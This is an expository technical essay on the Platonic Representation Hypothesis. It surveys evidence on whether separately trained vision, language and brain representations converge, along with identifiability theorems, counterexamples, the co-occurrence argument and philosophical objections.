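If two representations had the same shape, we might be able to translate between them without knowing which items correspond. Rishi Jha and colleagues proposed this in 2025 for *text embeddings*, the vectors that models assign to passages of text, and called it the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their method learns from two separate collections of vectors, with no passage known to appear in both. It relies partly on *cycle consistency*, which requires a vector translated into the other space and back to return to where it started.

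A simpler method groups the vectors in each space into clusters, then matches clusters across the spaces by comparing the pattern of distances between clusters within each space. These matches give rough guesses about which items correspond. The method then finds the rotation that best fits the guesses, uses it to make better guesses, and repeats.

Matching shapes doesn't guarantee a correct translation. In the six-item example, both models use the positions 0, 1, 5, 6, 10 and 11, so the shapes fit perfectly without any adjustment. But this fit pairs the car in model A with the apple in model B. Researchers therefore need some known pairs to test a translation, even if they use none to learn it.

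Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied the simpler method to brain scans. Eight people had looked at thousands of photographs, and the researchers learned a separate representation for each person. They then learned translations between any two people using only photographs that the two hadn't both seen. They tested the translations on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. After translation, the correct photograph was the closest match 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. Learning the translations from known pairs raised this only to about 88%.

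The correlation between two people's lists of distances averaged 0.63, so a translation can evidently identify individual items even when the two geometries agree only moderately.

This result and the claim about text embeddings both concern spaces built from one kind of input. Researchers have also matched images with words without paired examples, but Koepke and colleagues object that such demonstrations used small, restricted datasets and don't scale to realistic collections.

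### Where agreement is strong, weak or absent

Shi and colleagues measured neighbour overlap at k = 10 in collections that grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Overlap fell as the collections grew, and the rate of decline can be compared directly between different kinds of pairs.

| Pair of models | Typical fall in overlap when the collection doubles |
|---|---|
| Same language model, different random seeds | under 1% |
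| Two different vision models | about 14% |
| A vision model and a language model | about 33% |
| Chance agreement | 50% |

Models that differ only in their random seed agree most strongly, and their agreement persists at finer and finer scales. The models compared were versions of Pythia with 410 million parameters. In van der Wal and colleagues' study, models of this size often gave different answers to individual questions, so stable neighbourhoods don't imply identical behaviour.

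Agreement between different models of the same modality also depends on depth. Usama and Chang divided each language model at the layer where its activity first revealed whether it would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models encoded the questions similarly, but their representations were much less alike as they produced their answers.

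A shared task can make at least some models more alike. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze. The networks had the same design but received their images through different, fixed vision models. Those attached to transformer-based vision models mostly grew more alike during training. The one attached to ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed different from the others. It was also the worst at planning in four of the five environments, so its weaker performance, and not only its architecture, may explain the difference.

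Across modalities, models agree reliably on broad neighbourhoods but only weakly on fine ones. We can expect a new language model to group cars with other vehicles, as vision models do, but not to place the same car nearest to a given one in a collection of millions. Exact distances match even less often. Agreement also rises unevenly with capability. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between text and video increased only slightly with stronger language models, and the overlap between text and audio did not increase. The captions for the sounds were very short, which may have kept the overlap low regardless of the language model.

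## When identical predictions force matching representations

To know whether the partial agreement between vision and language models has to increase, we need a theory of why separately trained networks should arrive at similar representations. The clearest theorem concerns two models that make exactly the same predictions.

### A theorem about the last layer

Many networks choose among a list of possible answers in the same way. The network turns the input x into a vector f(x) with M coordinates, and it has another vector g(y), also with M coordinates, for each answer y. The score of an answer is the inner product f(x)·g(y). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities,

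p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all the answers y′. In the language model GPT-2, x is the text so far, the answers are the possible next tokens, and f(x) is the network's activity just before its last linear layer. As Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, point out, BERT, GPT-3 and ordinary image classifiers have this form too.

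Roeder and colleagues prove that if two such models give every answer the same probability on every input, one model's input vectors are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the predictions determine it, so the representation is identifiable up to an invertible linear transformation.

The proof is short. Take two answers, y₁ and y₂, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sum cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is

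log [p(y₁|x)/p(y₂|x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x).

The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. Each pair of answers gives one linear equation connecting the first model's f(x) with the second model's f′(x). If M pairs have difference vectors that are linearly independent in both models, we can solve the resulting M equations for the M coordinates and get f′(x) = A f(x). The matrix A is the same for every input because the difference vectors don't depend on x. If the inputs are varied enough, the same argument shows that the answer vectors also match, apart from a constant shift.

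The *diversity condition* requires M independent differences, which takes at least M + 1 answers. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 coordinates and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it has more than enough answers. A classifier with 64 coordinates and ten categories fails the condition. With only ten answer vectors, most of the 64 directions have no effect on the scores, so the input vectors can vary freely in those directions.

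The theorem also applies only when both models have the same set of possible answers, so it can't explain agreement between a model that predicts words and one trained only on images.

### Stretching without changing a prediction

A linear map can greatly change which inputs look similar. Suppose M is 2 and there are three answers, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). An input at (1, 1) gives the answers scores of 1, 1 and 0, and an input at (1, −1) gives them scores of 1, −1 and 0. The two input vectors are perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of similarity, is 0.

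Now double the first coordinate of every input vector and halve the first coordinate of every answer vector. The inputs move to (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the first answer moves to (0.5, 0). Every score stays the same, and so does every probability, but the cosine is now

(4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

Stretching by a factor s gives a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1. We therefore can't tell from the predictions alone whether the model's representations of these two inputs point in nearly the same direction or nearly opposite directions.

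Nearest neighbours can also change. An input at (0, 0) is closer to one at (1, 0) than to one at (0, 1.5). Doubling the first coordinates moves (1, 0) to (2, 0), so the input at (0, 1.5) is now closer. Two models with identical predictions can therefore score below 1 on both neighbour overlap and CKA.

Roeder and colleagues avoided this problem by using *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors correlate as strongly as possible. A score of 1 means a linear map relates the two sets exactly. They trained pairs of networks to match the top half of a photograph with its bottom half, and found that CCA similarity rose with more training, more data and wider layers. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Correlations between the models were much stronger at the last layer than at the three earlier layers tested, which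 fits a theorem that covers only the last layer. But the four models had different widths and didn't make identical predictions, so the comparison didn't test the theorem directly.

### Almost the same predictions

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and nearly identical predictions don't guarantee matching representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small while their input vectors are far from any linear relationship.

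We can build such a pair with four categories and two coordinates. Each model has four answer vectors of length 10, pointing in the four compass directions. Their order around the compass is cat, dog, truck, ship in model A and cat, truck, dog, ship in model B. In both models, the vector for each picture has length 1 and points in the direction of the correct answer.

For a picture of a cat, both models then give a score of 10 to "cat", 0 to the two answers beside it and −10 to the one opposite. Both give "cat" a probability of 99.99%. The probability of "dog" is about 0.005% in model A and 0.0000002% in model B, and the KL divergence between the models is only about 0.0005. But no linear map turns A's vectors into B's, because a linear map would have to keep opposite vectors opposite, and the vectors for cats and trucks are opposite in model A but at right angles in model B.

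The KL divergence is so small because it weights each log ratio by the probability of the answer. The identifiability proof also uses the log ratios of unlikely answers, and the log ratio of "dog" to "cat" differs by 10 between these models. When Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the answer vectors from 3 to 18 in a simulation of this kind, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the CCA similarity never rose above 0.001. Two classifiers can therefore both come as close as we like to a perfect loss on their training data and still have unrelated representations.

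Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another it lay between the cars and the horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had a CCA similarity of only 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations, but weaker evidence about models with nearly equal predictions, because the KL divergence between the two runs' predictions was about 1.1. The researchers had also limited each representation to two coordinates, so all ten categories had to fit in a plane.

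To restore the link, we need a measure of closeness that takes unlikely answers seriously. Nielsen and colleagues compare log probabilities, rescale them by how much they vary, and take the largest discrepancy over answers and inputs. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

2Mε.

The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two coordinates and about 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 runs were about 1.55 apart, so the theorem gives no guarantee about them. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had closer predictions and more similar representations, even where the bound was too loose to explain this.

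*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) measures the distance between the models' scores before softmax. This distance is zero exactly when a linear map relates the representations, and a small distance again limits how dissimilar they can be. The limit is looser if the smallest singular value of a matrix built from the answer vectors is small. In that case the answer vectors barely extend in some direction, and the input vectors can change a lot in that direction with little effect on the scores.

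### More tasks, more capacity, simpler solutions

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on one model of reality. They give three reasons to expect this, each with its own premises, and they don't assume that models make the same predictions.

One reason models may develop similar representations is that they are learning more tasks. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a model that must perform many tasks than for one that performs a few. If few enough remain, two models should end up with similar representations.

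The premise is sound, but a smaller set can still have more than one member. The condition x² = 1 allows far fewer numbers than x² ≤ 4, but both −1 and 1 satisfy it. However many inputs and answers are added, the representations in softmax models can still differ by a linear map, which has 768², or about 590,000, free numbers when M is 768. In modular addition, networks can answer every sum correctly with many different sets of frequencies. Huh and colleagues also restrict the argument to models that must do well on many tasks. Specialized systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, may have little in common.

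Greater capacity is another reason representations might match. If a best representation exists, two small networks may settle on different approximations because neither can express it. Two networks large enough to express it will agree if training finds it. The similarity of wider networks in Roeder and colleagues' and Nielsen and colleagues' experiments fits this account. But a larger network can also express more of the alternatives that fit the data equally well, so capacity alone could just as easily make networks differ.

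They answer that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, that this bias is stronger in larger networks, and that few solutions are simple. This is the most important of the three reasons because only it distinguishes between solutions that perform equally well.

However, what counts as simple depends on the training. In linear regression, gradient descent can favour the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients or the one with the smallest sum of their absolute values, depending on how the model is parameterised and initialised. Several solutions can also be equally simple, such as those that use different frequencies for modular addition with a prime modulus.

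A preference for simplicity can still remove some of the freedom that identical predictions leave. Suppose we prefer the vectors whose squared lengths have the smallest sum. In the stretching example, the sum over all five vectors is 6 before stretching and 11.25 after, so we prefer the original vectors, whose inputs are perpendicular. In general, minimising this sum while holding the predictions fixed leaves only rotations and reflections, which don't change any cosine. Ordinary weight decay penalises the network's parameters rather than these vectors, so it needn't have exactly this effect.

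### When noisy training selects one solution

*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) proves that two sufficiently wide deep linear networks, each embedded in a larger model and trained by SGD, end with the same representation, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. Such a network, whose layers only multiply by matrices, can stretch its vectors in one layer and shrink them again in the next without changing its output. Most of the solutions with the lowest loss therefore have different internal representations, so the match depends on how the networks are trained.

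In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain that this holds for networks of different widths and depths trained on different data, and for every pair of layers. They attribute the result to "entropic forces", which arise because SGD is irreversible. With infinitely small steps and no noise, conserved quantities such as a² − b² in the two-parameter model would preserve the differences between runs.

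This is the strongest convergence result here, since it requires neither identical predictions nor identical designs. However, it applies to linear networks, and the networks in the vision and language experiments are not linear. Ziyin and Chuang also identify at least six ways the result can fail.

### The smallest machine with a given behaviour

We could also call a model simple if it has few internal states, as Cifuentes (2026) does in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*. A *transducer* is a machine with hidden states that responds to each action with an output and a new state, either of which may be random. One of his examples has two states and outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on as long as we choose the action "continue". Another has four states but behaves identically, and merging its states in pairs gives the two-state machine.

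Earlier work showed that machines with the same behaviour can't always be reduced to a single smallest machine. Such a reduction would give them a common core, however wasteful their designs. Cifuentes proves that it can be impossible even if we allow it to be slightly inaccurate.

A single smallest machine does exist for two restricted types of transducer. In a *predictive* transducer, the current state, the action and the output together determine the next state. In a *linear* transducer, the states are vectors and each step multiplies them by a matrix. Cifuentes proves that for both types, under some further conditions, a small change in behaviour changes the smallest machine only slightly. For linear transducers, the change in the machine is at most proportional to the change in behaviour, provided the change in behaviour is small enough.

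To apply these results to neural networks, we have to assume that a network contains such a machine in close to its smallest form. Experiments have found some signs of predictive transducers inside trained networks, but according to Cifuentes, nobody has yet found linear ones. Even the smallest linear machine is unique only up to an invertible change of coordinates, so the stretching problem arises here too.

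### An argument from co-occurrence

None of these reasons tells us which representation networks should converge on. Huh and colleagues offer one candidate, based on how often things occur together. Their argument has four premises:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events, drawn from some probability distribution.
2. Each kind of data records these events one to one, so every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, and no two events have the same ones.
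3. A model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random.
4. The model has enough data and capacity to do this perfectly, and the world is regular enough for inner products to express the result.

Under premises 3 and 4, the inner product of two observations' vectors equals their *pointwise mutual information* (PMI),

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

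plus a constant. PMI is zero if two things occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leashes in 5%, and both in 4%. Chance predicts 0.5%, so they occur together eight times as often as expected, and their PMI is log 8, or about 2.08. By premise 2, the pictures and the words have the same frequencies as the events, so an image model and a text model both arrive at 2.08.

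The conclusion is stronger than the identifiability theorem's because the same function produces both vectors in an inner product, so no separate answer vectors can compensate for stretching. If we stretch (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), their inner product rises from 0 to 3 and the model's predictions change. A complete table of inner products determines the vectors up to rotations and reflections.

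But the argument covers only models trained in this way. Language models that predict the next token, including OpenLLaMA, have separate vectors for inputs and answers.

The most doubtful premise is that images and text carry the same information. Suppose half of the dogs are small and half are large. Small dogs appear with a leash in 3.5% of all scenes and large dogs in 0.5%. The PMI with "leash" is log 14, or 2.64, for small dogs and log 2, or 0.69, for large ones. An image model can learn both values, but if the only word for either in the text is "dog", a language model can learn only the combined value of 2.08.

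Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They doubt that language can fully convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and note that a belief in free speech is hard to draw. They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the amount of information shared by two kinds of data sets an upper limit on how closely their models can agree. This version fits the finding that more detailed captions bring language models closer to vision models. But it means that vision and language models could improve indefinitely without ever sharing a single representation.

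They also tested the co-occurrence idea on colours. They built one representation from the colours that appear together in CIFAR-10 photographs and took others from language models. All of them roughly reproduced how people arrange colours by similarity. This is encouraging, but colour is a small domain in which words and pixels plausibly have similar patterns, so the result is weak evidence about abstract subjects.

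### Shared attributes, different weights

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, try to explain why models agree on neighbours more than on distances. They propose that every object has a small number of attributes, and that a model represents the object by adding up one direction for each attribute. Each object's attributes are the same for all models, but the directions, the weight given to each attribute and the random errors differ.

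Suppose a dog has the attributes "animal" and "pet", a wolf has "animal" and "wild", and a car has "vehicle" and "metal". If the attributes' directions are perpendicular and all the weights are 1, the cosine between dog and wolf is 0.5. If "animal" has a weight of 2 in another model, the cosine is 0.8. The cosine between dog and car is 0 in both. The dog is therefore closer to the wolf than to the car in both models, but how close it is to the wolf differs.

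Bangachev and colleagues extracted likely attributes with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These attributes often agreed more closely across images and text than the original vectors did. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than rare ones. The pattern suggested that errors shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the error.

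These results support the idea that shared attributes underlie some of the agreement. But the model assumes that every network has the same attributes, so it explains how shared attributes would affect similarity scores but doesn't explain why separate networks should discover the same ones. That assumption also needs direct testing, because being able to translate between two representations doesn't establish it. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that methods that translate well between two models don't reliably match their individual concepts one to one.

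### Agreement with the world

Even perfect agreement between models might not mean that they represent reality. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share much of their structure but reject the Platonic interpretation. They object that the probability distribution over events produces the events but doesn't represent them. A loaded die, similarly, produces sixes but doesn't represent its throws. They conclude that the distribution isn't the kind of thing that representations could converge on.

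This objection applies more to the wording than to the argument. A table of PMI values describes part of the distribution, and a network's inner products can encode that table. Ramidi and Scharp recognise that we can therefore restate the hypothesis as convergence on vectors that encode the table.

Their objection to treating all text and images as observations is harder to answer. The word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, the equivalent Portuguese words are also close together, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. Models can share this structure even though no one has ever observed a dragon. Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be just a label that links observations, with no physical meaning. That definition can include dragons, but convergence would then be evidence of shared patterns in human culture as much as of the structure of the physical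 world. Ramidi and Scharp favour this kind of explanation, in which text and images have similar patterns because both reflect people's shared experience.

They also separate claims that the Platonic hypothesis tends to combine. Models may share structure without that shared structure growing. It may grow without becoming more accurate, and it may be accurate without describing anything fundamental. Similarity scores are direct evidence only about whether models share structure and whether that structure is growing.

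*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) makes a related mathematical distinction. Roeder and colleagues' theorem relates two learned representations to each other, but relating either one to the true variables behind the data requires a separate proof, with assumptions about how those variables produced the data.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, also ask what an internal state represents. Suppose a state becomes active for dogs and also for horses in poor light. It could represent dogs and be wrong about the horses, or represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Two networks might both have this state and agree perfectly, so comparing them can't settle which description is correct.

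Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends partly on how the rest of the system uses the state. If later layers use it to produce the word "dog", and training corrects the network when the animal is a horse, we have a reason to call the horse case an error. They therefore recommend tracing how a network uses its representations in particular tasks. Their criticism doesn't affect the weaker claim that networks converge on similar statistical structure, and a forecaster needs only that similarity to predict one network's representation from another's.
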